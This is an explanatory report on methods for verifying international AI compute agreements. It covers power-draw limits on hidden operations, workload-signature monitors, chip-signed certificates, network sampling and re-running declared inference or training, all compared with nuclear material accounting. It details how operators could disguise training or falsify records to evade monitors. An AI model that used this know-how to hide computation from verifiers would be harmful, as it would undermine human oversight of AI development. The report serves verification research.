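operations explained = declared operations × (hardware utilization ÷ model utilization)

Hardware utilization is the full count and model utilization the unique count, so their ratio allows for repeated calculation.

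*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, describes a run in which the chips performed 1.5 times the declared 10^25 operations. If the verifier requires measured operations to equal declared ones, the strictest choice, a third of the measured operations are unexplained and an honest developer looks guilty. If the verifier allows a ratio of 1.5, a developer who repeated no computation could hide 5 × 10^24 operations.

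Google's published figures for PaLM, a 2022 language model, suggest a smaller ratio of 1.25, based on hardware utilization of 57.8% and model utilization of 46.2%. The right ratio depends on the chip's memory and the developer's software, so no single number would suit everybody. Baker and colleagues would set an agreed ratio and require developers to stay below it. A limit of 1 would ban repeated calculation and substantially reduce efficiency. Text generation doesn't normally involve repeated calculation, so the power method suits it better than the efficiency method.

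The two methods also conflict when the verifier applies them to the same training run. The efficiency method assumes the developer has maximized unique operations per hour, which developers often do by repeating some calculations, while the strict version of the power method assumes they repeat nothing.

The larger difficulty is energy efficiency. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) analyzes how much undeclared work a power reading cannot rule out. It describes a chip's power as the energy used per operation times the rate of operations, plus an overhead for idle circuits, cooling and so on. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data sits and the chip's voltage. One analysis of an older manufacturing process found a range of 0.03 to 100 picojoules for arithmetic and on-chip memory access.

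The operator controls all of these conditions, and an outside meter records none of them separately. A little expensive work and a lot of cheap work can therefore produce the same reading. From the range of possible costs, Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit on the hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ [(highest − lowest cost of a declared operation) × declared operations + uncertain overhead energy] ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

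Suppose the operator declares 100 operations that could each use between 10 and 13 units of energy, each hidden operation uses at least 6, and the overhead is known exactly. The verifier has to accept any total up to 1,300 units, but the declared work may have used only 1,000. The remaining 300 could be enough for 50 hidden operations, half as many as the operator declared.

Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, and the tighter of the two constraints sets the limit. A lot of hidden work can fit into that time, because an A100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If declared 16-bit work fills half the period, hidden 8-bit work in the other half could match the number of operations the chip could have done in 16-bit over the whole period.

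When Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy costs on A100s, the worst-case limit was 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared format, so the power reading excluded very little. That limit combines the most favorable value of each cost, and a real program may not be able to achieve them all at once. In a more realistic test, they found a schedule that matched the expected energy but still hid 0.41 of capacity. With the most information and the strictest conditions, such as a verifier who could rerun the declared work at the chip's observed settings, the limit fell to 0.059.

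Even 5.9% would be above the level inspectors expect at a reprocessing plant, where a 1% error gives a detection threshold of about 3.3% of the yearly throughput. The two figures are of similar size but not quite alike, since 5.9% is a limit against a deliberate cheat and 3.3% is a statistical threshold. However, the 5.9% came from a few chips under conditions an operator would have to accept.

An honest operator would fail the power test if its work used more energy than the verifier's highest estimate, for example because its chips were old or running hot. Only a high total counts against the operator, since hidden work can only increase energy use.

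Baker and colleagues also note that a reading might fit several kinds of work. Suppose one server's reading fits 100 operations of workload A or 200 of B, while another server's fits 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator who declared the 100-operation option on both servers could have done 400 operations while declaring only 200. They suggest accepting only combinations of declared work that make nearly the best use of the hardware.

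### How good the meters are

Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter, so a better instrument cannot lower their limits. Real meters add some error, but good ones add little. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025), a study of the energy use of AI models, describes checking a server with four H100s against a calibrated external meter with a stated accuracy of 0.07% plus 0.04% of the measuring range.

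The sensors built into accelerators are less reliable. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) reports that their readings are usually within a few percent of those from external meters. But Nvidia's sensors update only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) cites earlier tests in which Nvidia's reporting tool sampled only about a quarter of the running time on recent chips and so understated the energy used.

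A worse problem for verification is that the operator's software reads the built-in sensors and could report false values. External meters avoid this. A few ordinary electricity meters could cover a whole data center, but the verifier would then have to subtract the power used by cooling, processors and network equipment. Measuring each accelerator separately might mean redesigning the server to fit a sensor between every chip and its power supply.

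A chip that counted its own operations securely would avoid the conversion from energy. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but its designers meant them for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari says tamper-resistant counters need research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, plus four years for enough of the new chips to enter use.

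### Matching physical signatures

The signature method doesn't require a figure for utilization. The verifier learns what a declared workload looks like on a sensor, then counts the hours that look like it:

hours explained = hours with the expected physical signature

A workload's signature could be a pattern of power draw or data traffic. The verifier could record it by running the workload on similar chips, or the operator could predict it from a model of the workload. Scher and Thiergart suggest a third option, in which an inspector temporarily reads the code on the operator's own chips and records their power draw. After that, the inspector needs to see only the power draw, unless the readings change.

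Measuring accelerator-hours from workload signatures works only if each workload's signature is distinctive and stable, and nobody can do the work in fewer hours while keeping the same signature. An honest operator could fail the check if it updated its software, replaced hardware or started an unrecorded job.

Some recent experiments have tested whether power readings can distinguish types of work. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. Since then, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, have recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200, a newer version of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings a second, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

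Gargiulo and Kulp's software sorted the recordings into training, text generation and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not encountered before. Training was recognizable mainly by the optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's internal numbers. Memory speed limits this step, so power use dips briefly. Accuracy barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, which suggests that slower and cheaper equipment would be enough.

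An accuracy of 97% is low for an account that runs continuously. If the errors occurred at the same rate all day, the software would misclassify about 43 minutes of each accelerator's time per day. The 3% error is larger than the balance error expected at any type of nuclear plant in the IAEA's table.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which they disguised training. After they trained the software on some disguises, it detected three new ones at least 99% of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a test for the power dip raised detection of the hardest to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

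Built-in sensors would be easier to cheat. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings from the chips' own monitoring software to detect training among 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, 40 text-generation and other inference workloads, and 19 non-AI workloads. Average accuracy was 98.2%, but it fell to 42.6% for the most effective disguise.

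These two studies taught software to recognize training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested the method in which the verifier records only permitted work and flags everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 while it was idle, generating text or training a small model. The software learned from recordings of permitted work and then ran as a monitor.

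The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with text generation, typically three seconds after the training began. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

A single alarm is a weak basis for estimating a rate, but at that rate the hypothetical hall's 1,000 accelerators would produce about 2,700 alarms a day. For an account of hours, the time wrongly flagged matters more. Kimpson's software flagged 0.6% of the periods in which the chip was writing answers and 0.1% of idle periods. If it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the hall's 660,000 non-idle hours, about 4,000 hours would be unexplained, far fewer than the 193,000-hour difference between 35% and 50% utilization.

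On this evidence, signatures close the balance much more tightly than utilization estimates do. But Kimpson tested only one chip and one small model over a few days, without an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to the monitor. A large data center runs many models on thousands of chips, and each chip, cable and software version may alter the signature.

The recordings of permitted work are also a weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of genuine idle time. That failure is obvious, but if an operator ran training while the verifier was recording, the monitor could come to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. Testing the monitor on known training work exposes some of these hidden failures, but not all.

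### Power measured for a whole building

Fitting a probe to every accelerator would be a large job, so a verifier would prefer to measure power where it enters the building. The rhythm of training might still be detectable there, as thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data center's power draw and wrote software that tracks the rhythm of a training run even when it drifts, as it does in real runs because all the chips wait for the slowest one and faults can slow a run for seconds or hours. With five-minute samples and only two meter readings a second, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

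A day contains 288 five-minute samples, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per sample means about three false alarms a day at an honest site. A stricter rule applied to a full day of samples gave a false alarm on one honest day in a thousand, and the software still caught 87% of the best-disguised runs. In small experiments, that disguise required 93 to 267% more computing to train an equally good model.

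With this overhead, a secret run that would normally need 1 million accelerator-hours would need between 1.9 million and 3.7 million, which would be harder to hide among the unexplained hours. Signatures and the hour balance therefore support each other, although nobody has yet tested them together.

The traces in Kimpson and colleagues' study came from a model, not from a real data center. The method also detects any load with a similar rhythm, so another kind of synchronized calculation could trigger the alarm. It shows only that some training took place, not how many accelerators took part.

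Even a sensor that perfectly separated training from text generation would miss some of the computing that goes into training a model. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, and producing that text looks like ordinary text generation on a sensor. Baker and colleagues therefore consider the distinction between training and other use too coarse for most of the rules they study. Matching each hour to a particular declared job would be more informative, but it would require more signatures and more access.

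### How much can stay unexplained

In Scher and Thiergart's version of compute accounting, a data center operator has to show only that the unverified accelerator-hours are too few for a violation. The same percentage error can therefore be harmless at one site and serious at another.

The hypothetical hall of 1,000 H100s passes this test even on the least favorable figures in the table. Its 211,000 unexplained hours a month add up to about 2.5 million a year. At 50% utilization, those hours could provide 4.5 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 9.0 × 10^24 in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak rate. Both totals are below 10^25. The chip count alone gives a much weaker bound, because 1,000 H100s running nonstop at their 8-bit peak could do 6.2 × 10^25 operations in a year.

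An operator can also remove hours from the account by showing that the chips could not have taken part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections are fast enough for text but not for the results that chips exchange during large-scale training. Nobody would need to estimate these chips' utilization.

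They think an operator could do this within a year using existing technology, and that it would be harder to evade than most measurements of chip activity. But the slow connections could hinder image and video services. Developers are also learning to train models with less communication between chips, so limits that work today might have to become tighter and more costly.

### The European Union's 30% margin

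The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address the same conversion from the other direction, requiring developers of general-purpose models to estimate how many operations went into training. Developers may use either of two methods. The hardware-based approach multiplies GPU-hours by peak speed and utilization, as in the Commission's example of the image-generating model. The architecture-based approach calculates the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. Developers must keep records of their method and stay within the 30% margin, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

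A developer using the hardware-based approach calculates operations from known hours. A verifier closing the balance uses the efficiency method to do the reverse, calculating hours from operations. Both calculations depend on utilization, which the developer can measure but the verifier has to estimate. The architecture-based approach doesn't use utilization, so a regulator who obtained both developer estimates could compare them.

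The Commission's guidelines require developers to count the computing used for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic training data, as well as for the main training run, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A verifier who treated all text generation as harmless would therefore miss some of this computing.

A margin of 30% is very wide by nuclear standards. If it is an outer limit, like the detection threshold of 3.3 times sigma, then sigma is about 9%. The IAEA expects a sigma of 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 0.2% at an enrichment plant. On Meta's run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 30% is 1.1 × 10^25, which is more than the 10^25 threshold.

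The margin is reasonable because the estimate is used to decide which developers have extra duties, not to search for a second, secret model. A developer whose model took 1.3 × 10^25 operations could report 9.1 × 10^24 and escape the presumption, but most models are not that close to the threshold, and the Commission can still designate a model on other grounds.

A verifier looking for hidden work would need a margin much smaller than 30%. Thirty percent of Meta's 30.84 million hours is 9.3 million hours, enough for about 1.4 × 10^25 operations at 43% utilization. The 3.3% threshold used for a reprocessing plant would reduce this to about 1 million hours, or 1.6 × 10^24 operations.

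## Recording compute use as countable entries

A balance of accelerator-hours leaves a remainder because the verifier has to infer from outside what the chips did. A data center could instead keep a numbered, signed record of every job, much as a fuel factory turns powder into numbered assemblies. Inspectors could then sample the list of records, as they sample cans of plutonium.

Such an account can contain false records of jobs that didn't run as described, or it can omit jobs. Most of the proposals deal better with false records than with missing ones.

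### Certificates issued by chips

Baker and colleagues describe how chips could produce the records themselves, as workload certificates. Their scheme needs secure boot, a feature that stops a chip from starting with software that lacks an approved signature. A job would then leave its record in four steps:

1. The operator loads the job and declares whether it is training or inference (running a finished model). The declaration also lists where in memory the model, the training data and the users' data will be.
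2. The approved software compares the declaration with the code and with the data moving through the chips.
3. The software signs a certificate of the result, or of a log that the verifier can test later.
4. The chip adds one to a stored count of certificates, which nobody can turn back.

The software has to check data inside the cluster because an operator could disguise a trained model as ordinary output.

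At an inspection, the chip reports its count and signs it together with a new random number from the verifier. If the count was 1,204 at the last inspection and is now 1,291, the operator must produce 87 certificates. If the certificates are numbered, the verifier can tell which are missing. The chip could store the count by burning tiny fuses. The count could include jobs still in progress.

Baker and colleagues describe other ways to expose a missing certificate. Chips that never lose power could keep all their certificates in memory. Chips could send in certificates regularly and limit their own functions if no receipt came back in time. Or each certificate could record the accelerator-hours the job took, so an operator who hid one could not account for all the site's hours.

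A large job could leave certificates on thousands of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests having "guarantee processors" combine these certificates into one with a broader claim about the job, much as a nuclear accountant enters several items as one batch.

The count covers only what a chip does while it runs the approved software. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a second counter that advances whenever the chip runs without that software, along with randomly timed checks or electricity meters. The scheme also depends on the chip's security. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's private key, and a stolen signing key could produce false certificates. Baker and colleagues think on-chip records could eventually have the smallest margins of error of any method they study. However, insecure chips might need replacing first,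 and the software for checking declarations is still an open research problem.

### Sampling network traffic

A verifier who doesn't trust the chips could record the data passing between them with network taps, devices that copy the data on a cable. Links between chips carry around a terabyte a second and links between servers around a tenth of that, so a tap would fill a 1-terabyte drive within about 10 seconds. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that taps keep only random samples.

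The samples would include kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to calculate. The verifier would re-run some of the kernels on chips that both sides had secured, to confirm that each instruction does what it should. It would then have to show that the sampled traffic came only from the declared program, either by predicting the traffic from the program or by reconstructing the program from the traffic. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem.

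If the verifier could reliably sample and check network traffic, small samples would be enough. When undeclared work produces 5% of the traffic, 60 random samples have a 95% chance of including some of it. An undeclared job would send traffic even if it left no certificate. Taps between servers reveal less than taps between chips, but taps between chips would require changes to some of the most advanced and proprietary parts of the hardware.

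### Re-running parts of the declared work

A verifier can also check by redoing some of the work. For inference, the verifier re-runs a random sample of prompts. For training, the developer saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and the verifier re-runs the training between randomly chosen pairs of consecutive checkpoints. Baker and colleagues trace this method to a 2021 proposal by Jia and colleagues.

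A matching result shows that the declared work leads to the declared model, but not that the developer did that work, because someone might be able to construct a false history that also matches. Choi and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for claims about training data and, according to Baker and colleagues, called the two requirements faithfulness and uniqueness.

Random sampling is unlikely to expose a false training history that has few faults. Suppose a developer joins parts of different training runs and presents them as one run of 1,000 segments, with a single false join. Re-running 100 segments has a 10% chance of finding it, and by the IAEA's sampling formula, a 95% chance would require re-running 950. The verifier therefore also needs tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment.

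Choi and colleagues proposed such tests and ran experiments to support some of them. One test checks whether a checkpoint has memorized the data it most recently trained on, as a real checkpoint should. They also proposed that the model's starting values and the order of its training data be verifiably random, so the developer cannot choose them to fit a false history. In some of their experiments, the random variation between honest runs was small compared with the signs of cheating.

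This evidence is limited. Baker and colleagues describe the tests as rules of thumb that new methods might defeat. Developers also cannot fix the order of the data in advance when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

A verifier who uses re-runs to support a balance of accelerator-hours also has to check how much computing each job needed. An operator who overstated that amount would have spare hours for something else. The verifier can look for duplicate jobs and unnecessary calculations, but Baker and colleagues expect unnecessary calculations to be harder to detect.

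### Commitments first, samples later

An operator who knows which records inspectors will choose can prepare them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working draft, Cankaya proposes preventing this by locking the records before anyone chooses a sample. The mailbox at fuel factories serves the same purpose.

The draft describes a design, not a working system. The design relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Anyone who has the data can recalculate the hash, but the hash doesn't reveal the data, and changing the data would change the hash.

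During normal operation, taps calculate hashes of everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and writes a manifest that lists what each range of hashes represents, such as an answer to a prompt or a file download.

For an audit, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into a guarded set of computers inside the data center. The operator trusts one of these computers, the verifier another and a third party another. Each computer recalculates the hashes, re-runs the job and checks it against the agreed rules. The computers release the audit's result only if they all agree. A machine that re-runs a job never receives the declared answer, so it cannot copy it.

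An audit can fail for three reasons:

- The data is missing or doesn't match its hash, which counts as a failure by the operator.
- The re-run gives a different result. The operator may have declared false details or different work, but there may also have been a technical fault, so the two sides investigate.
- The computers disagree with each other. No result leaves the room, and the two sides investigate that too.

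Cankaya points out that a verifier cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause was cheating or a fault. Excusing every mismatch lets an operator pass off cheating as faults, but the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating. When a worker breaks a seal by accident, nuclear inspectors can verify the material again. An agreement on computing would need its own procedure, which the draft does not specify.

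Unlike workload certificates, the design does not rely on chips that both sides trust. But it needs guards, cameras and sealed cabling, because an operator who could send data past the taps could keep that data out of the record. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' prompts for a month costs on the order of 0.01% as much as processing them. Privacy is a greater concern than cost, since the data could include medical records or state secrets. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own.

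### How many records to check

The table gives Cankaya's figures for the chance that a random sample contains at least one false record.

| Records checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the list. By the IAEA's formula, about 3,000 are enough for a million records or a billion. If a site had 200,000 accelerators and every record covered the same amount of work, 0.1% of the records would cover the work of 200 accelerators. Over a year that is about 1.75 million accelerator-hours, or 6% of the total Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

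Sampling also works well against slow cheating because fresh random samples don't share a systematic error, as the monthly balances at Rokkasho do. If 0.01% of records were false and inspectors checked 3,000 a day, they would have a 26% chance of finding a false record on a given day and 95% within ten days.

These figures weight all records equally, but one record might cover a chat message and another a month of training. Suppose a site has 1,000 job records, and one of them is false and covers half of the site's accelerator-hours. Inspectors who checked 100 records at random would have a 10% chance of checking the false one. If they instead picked accelerator-hours at random and checked the job each one belonged to, five picks would give them a 97% chance.

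Cankaya's alternative to the guarded room is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an operator prove the result of a calculation without showing the data. Proofs are slow to produce. In one test Cankaya cites, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model. But the verifier needs proofs for only a small sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 accelerators in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If none of the proofs failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. This assumes a small model, and a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many accelerators to produce the proofs.

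### How exactly inference can be repeated

Checking a sample of jobs works only if honest jobs pass, but the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to choose the most likely word every time.

Much of this variation comes from rounding. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Accelerators split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together.

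Karvonen and colleagues designed a check that tolerates these differences. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using random numbers to choose among likely tokens. If the verifier has the same random numbers, the choices are almost fully determined. The verifier feeds in the whole answer, works out which token the model should have chosen at each point, and measures how far the operator's choices differ. The check is often three to five times faster than writing the answer.

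The tests covered three open models in nine setups each, with about a million tokens per setup. Five setups were honest but used different chips or software, and four contained a deliberate change. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest setups. After 300 tokens, the check could almost perfectly identify a model whose internal numbers had been compressed to four bits. If the operator also saved a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, the check needed only two tokens.

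Small changes were harder to detect when the operator's and verifier's hardware differed. With one model, the check could reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the choices from a few thousand tokens when the hardware matched, but not when honest results came from a mixture of chips. A verifier who allows for honest variation therefore also leaves some room for dishonest changes.

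Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tried to remove this room by recording what causes the variation. Inference gave identical results to the last bit when five things stayed the same:

- the model of chip
- the AI model's exact internal numbers
- the way the job was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together

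Only the batch size changes while a service is running, so the operator would have to record one extra whole number per step. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added up partial results in an unpredictable order.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates four Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, so the verifier would not need the same hardware. In a test of one component of a small language model, the program exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values. It has not reproduced the mixture-of-experts models that most leading developers use, though Cankaya expects the method to extend to them.

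The checking would take little computing. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day would give a 96% chance of detection if 0.1% of records were false, and would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used by a service that handles 2 trillion tokens a day. Three large server processors could do the basic arithmetic, but imitating the accelerators' rounding would take at least ten times as many.

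Other developers have changed their software so that batch size does not affect the output. Cankaya reports that an early version from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran about 20% slower, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, claimed minimal slowdown in 2026. The drawback for verification is that the output no longer reveals the batch size.

Baker and colleagues suggested integer arithmetic as the simplest remedy, because the order in which integers are added doesn't change their sum. But compressing a model to integers does not guarantee consistent results. The unpredictable results that Cankaya found came from software that converts integers back into floating-point numbers. In *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of models used for text search, repeated runs matched, but one integer format gave results that changed with the other inputs in the batch, and by far more than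 the floating-point formats did.

### Training is harder to repeat

The experiments by Karvonen and Cankaya covered only inference. Training also involves calculating how to adjust the model and combining the adjustments from many chips, and some common software does this in an unpredictable order. But Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, according to Baker and colleagues, and Cankaya says that developers of leading models already prefer deterministic software. Still, it is easier to make training reproducible inside one company than to reproduce it on a verifier's separate, smaller cluster, which may divide the sums differently.

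Verification also takes more compute because training leaves fewer and larger records. Suppose Meta had divided its run of 30.84 million accelerator-hours into 1,000 segments, and a tenth of them were false. A verifier would have to re-run 29 segments for a 95% chance of finding a false one. That would take 894,000 accelerator-hours, or 37 days on 1,000 accelerators as fast as Meta's.

With 10,000 segments, the same 29 checks would take less than four days, but Meta would have had to keep ten times as many checkpoints. At two bytes for each of the model's 405 billion parameters, 10,000 checkpoints would fill 8.1 petabytes. The drives would cost about $365,000 at the price Baker and colleagues use, $90 for 2 terabytes. That would add about 0.6% to the cost of the run, which would be about $62 million at their price of $2 per GPU-hour. A full checkpoint also holds other data needed to resume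 training, which would raise the storage cost.

### Records and fuel assemblies

Inspectors can count compute records and sample them at random, as they do with numbered fuel assemblies, without estimating the utilization of every job. As in a fuel factory, an error made when converting bulk quantities into items carries over into the item account. If a chip signs a false description of a job, every later count will include the false record.

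A compute record is not comparable to a fuel assembly, because the assembly contains the uranium, while the record is only evidence of past computing. If some computing goes unrecorded, an inspector who checks only the records will find nothing missing. Records are also easy to copy, so each one has to identify the chips and times it covers. Otherwise an operator could use the same job to account for hours at two sites.

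Even a fuel factory needs a material balance as well as a list of its assemblies, and a data center needs a total of its accelerator-hours as well as its certificates. If the certificates from the hypothetical hall of 1,000 accelerators add up to 600,000 of its 720,000 hours in a month, the other 120,000 still have to be explained, even if every certificate is genuine.

Job records make the total number of accelerator-hours easier to check. The verifier can re-run a sample of jobs on the same type of chip and measure how long the work takes. A complete list of jobs would also show which recordings of permitted work Kimpson's monitor needs.

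The total could still omit some computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* leaves open how to stop an operator from bringing in the results of undeclared computing and presenting them as training data. One site's records could all be correct even if another site had done part of the work.

Cankaya suggests two ways to test for unrecorded work within a site. The verifier could simulate how much memory and processing capacity the declared jobs should occupy, then compare this with the output they produced. The verifier could also fill the memory of a group of servers with random data, leaving no room for a hidden program, and check that all the data is there. This test would interrupt work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included the disks. The draft has no results yet for the first test and refers to research that other groups have not yet published.

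## One data center accounted for both ways

Researchers have so far tested the parts of these methods separately, so comparing the two accounts across a whole site requires a hypothetical example. Suppose a company declares a data center with 100,000 accelerators. A verifier must find out whether all the chips are still there and whether anyone has used them for an undeclared training run.

Each accelerator has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, about the same as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Training achieves 40% of that, counting only unique operations, so one accelerator does 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. The site has 876 million accelerator-hours available in a year of 8,760 hours.

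The verifier is looking for a hidden run of one of two sizes. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations is twice the European Union's threshold and about half of Meta's main run for Llama 3.1 405B. The other size, 10^24 operations, is the largest run that a draft treaty from MIRI would allow.

| Hidden run | Accelerator-hours | Accelerators needed for a full year | Time on the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 operations | 13.9 million | 1,586 | 5.8 days |
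| 10^24 operations | 0.69 million | 80 | 7 hours |

These figures assume that no accelerator breaks down. The calculations below also assume that every check of a chip gives the right answer and that measurement errors follow a normal distribution.

### The count

The IAEA's sampling formula gives the number of random checks that inspectors need for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

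| Chips missing | Checks needed | Operations the missing chips could do in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 2,952 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 25,887 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

A company that wanted to do the larger run elsewhere within a year would have to remove 1,586 chips, which inspectors could detect with 189 checks. The smaller run would need only 80 chips, and detecting their removal would take 3,676 checks, or under 4% of the site's chips. At five minutes per check, that would take one inspector about 38 working days. Finding ten missing chips would take one inspector more than a working year, but ten chips could do only an eighth of the smaller run in a year.

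More work therefore always improves the count. But the count cannot detect a run on chips that never leave their racks, which is the easier way to cheat at a site that already has the power, cooling and engineers.

### The balance

To detect that kind of run, the verifier compares the 876 million available hours with the hours accounted for by declared work and verified idle time. Hidden use has to exceed 3.29 sigma for the verifier to detect it with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss.

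| | Error of 1% | Error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma | 8.8 million hours | 88 million hours |
| Detection threshold | 28.8 million hours | 288 million hours |
| Accelerators that could run all year below the threshold | 3,290 | 32,900 |
| Chance of an alarm after one run of 2 × 10^25 | 48% | 7% |
| Chance of an alarm after one run of 10^24 | 6% | 5% |

Even with a 1% error, the threshold is about twice the larger run and 41 times the smaller one. With a 10% error, the balance is almost useless for detecting either run, since the alarm would sound 5% of the time even at an honest site. The 10% column is also more realistic for a verifier who relies on utilization estimates, because the European Commission's 30% margin implies a similar error.

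The verifier would need a sigma of 0.48% to detect the larger run reliably and 0.024% to detect the smaller one. The second figure is about the precision inspectors would need to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium at Rokkasho in a year.

The chance of detection also depends on the assumed speed of the hidden run. If the company trained in 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the peak speed and 50% utilization, the larger run would take 5.6 million hours, and the chance of an alarm at a 1% error would fall from 48% to 16%. Inspectors counting chips could respond by raising the number of checks from 189 to 471. A verifier closing a balance could not do the same, because checking more of the declared work does not remove the error.

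Monitoring power use as well would help more. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, disguising the rhythm of power use during training took at least 93% more computing. To hide the larger run from such a monitor, a company would need 26.8 million accelerator-hours, and the balance would then raise an alarm 92% of the time.

### Closing the balance more often

With shorter periods, the verifier compares a hidden run with the error in fewer hours.

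| Period | Hours available | Threshold at a 1% error | Operations below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 876 million | 28.8 million hours | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 72 million | 2.4 million hours | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Week | 16.8 million | 0.55 million hours | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| Day | 2.4 million | 0.08 million hours | 1.1 × 10^23 |

A verifier who closed the balance weekly would have a 99% chance of detecting a run of 10^24 operations that started and finished within the same week. Weekly testing would also produce more false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate per test, an honest site would trigger two or three a year.

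The threshold is 3,290 accelerators in every row because shorter periods reduce the available hours and the error by the same factor. Shorter periods do force a company that is cheating to work slowly. If it limited its hidden run to 1,000 accelerators, it would add only one sigma to each balance, but would take 19 months to complete 2 × 10^25 operations.

Errors in utilization are mostly systematic, so the threshold for a year of weekly balances would stay near 29 million hours, too high to reveal such slow work. If the errors were independent, the threshold would fall to 4 million hours, well below the larger run.

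### What the two accounts require

| | Counting chips | Balancing hours |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Data halls, stores, chip factories and shipments, plus suspected secret sites | Power supplies or network links of running servers, and declared code and data |
| Instruments | Serial numbers, signed replies, seals, cameras | Meters or network taps, and computers that both sides trust |
| Frequency | Every few months, at random times | Weekly or continuous |
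| Secrets at risk | Where the chips are and how many there are | Models, training data, algorithms, users' prompts |
| After a discrepancy | Find the chip or count again | Re-run declared work and examine saved records |
| Agreement it can support | Limits on who owns chips and how many | Limits on what or how much anyone computes |

Counting chips is closer to ready. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras, while most other methods would need years of development. The paper suggests that governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access.

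The number of instruments needed for a balance depends on the error the parties will accept. Baker and colleagues think small margins might require a sensor on every accelerator, which would mean 100,000 sensors at this site. Putting one on every 72-accelerator rack would take only 1,389 sensors but would measure less precisely.

The company would worry that a sensor might contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design, that the company take apart a random sample, and that the devices stay off the internet. Inspectors would also open a random sample to look for tampering.

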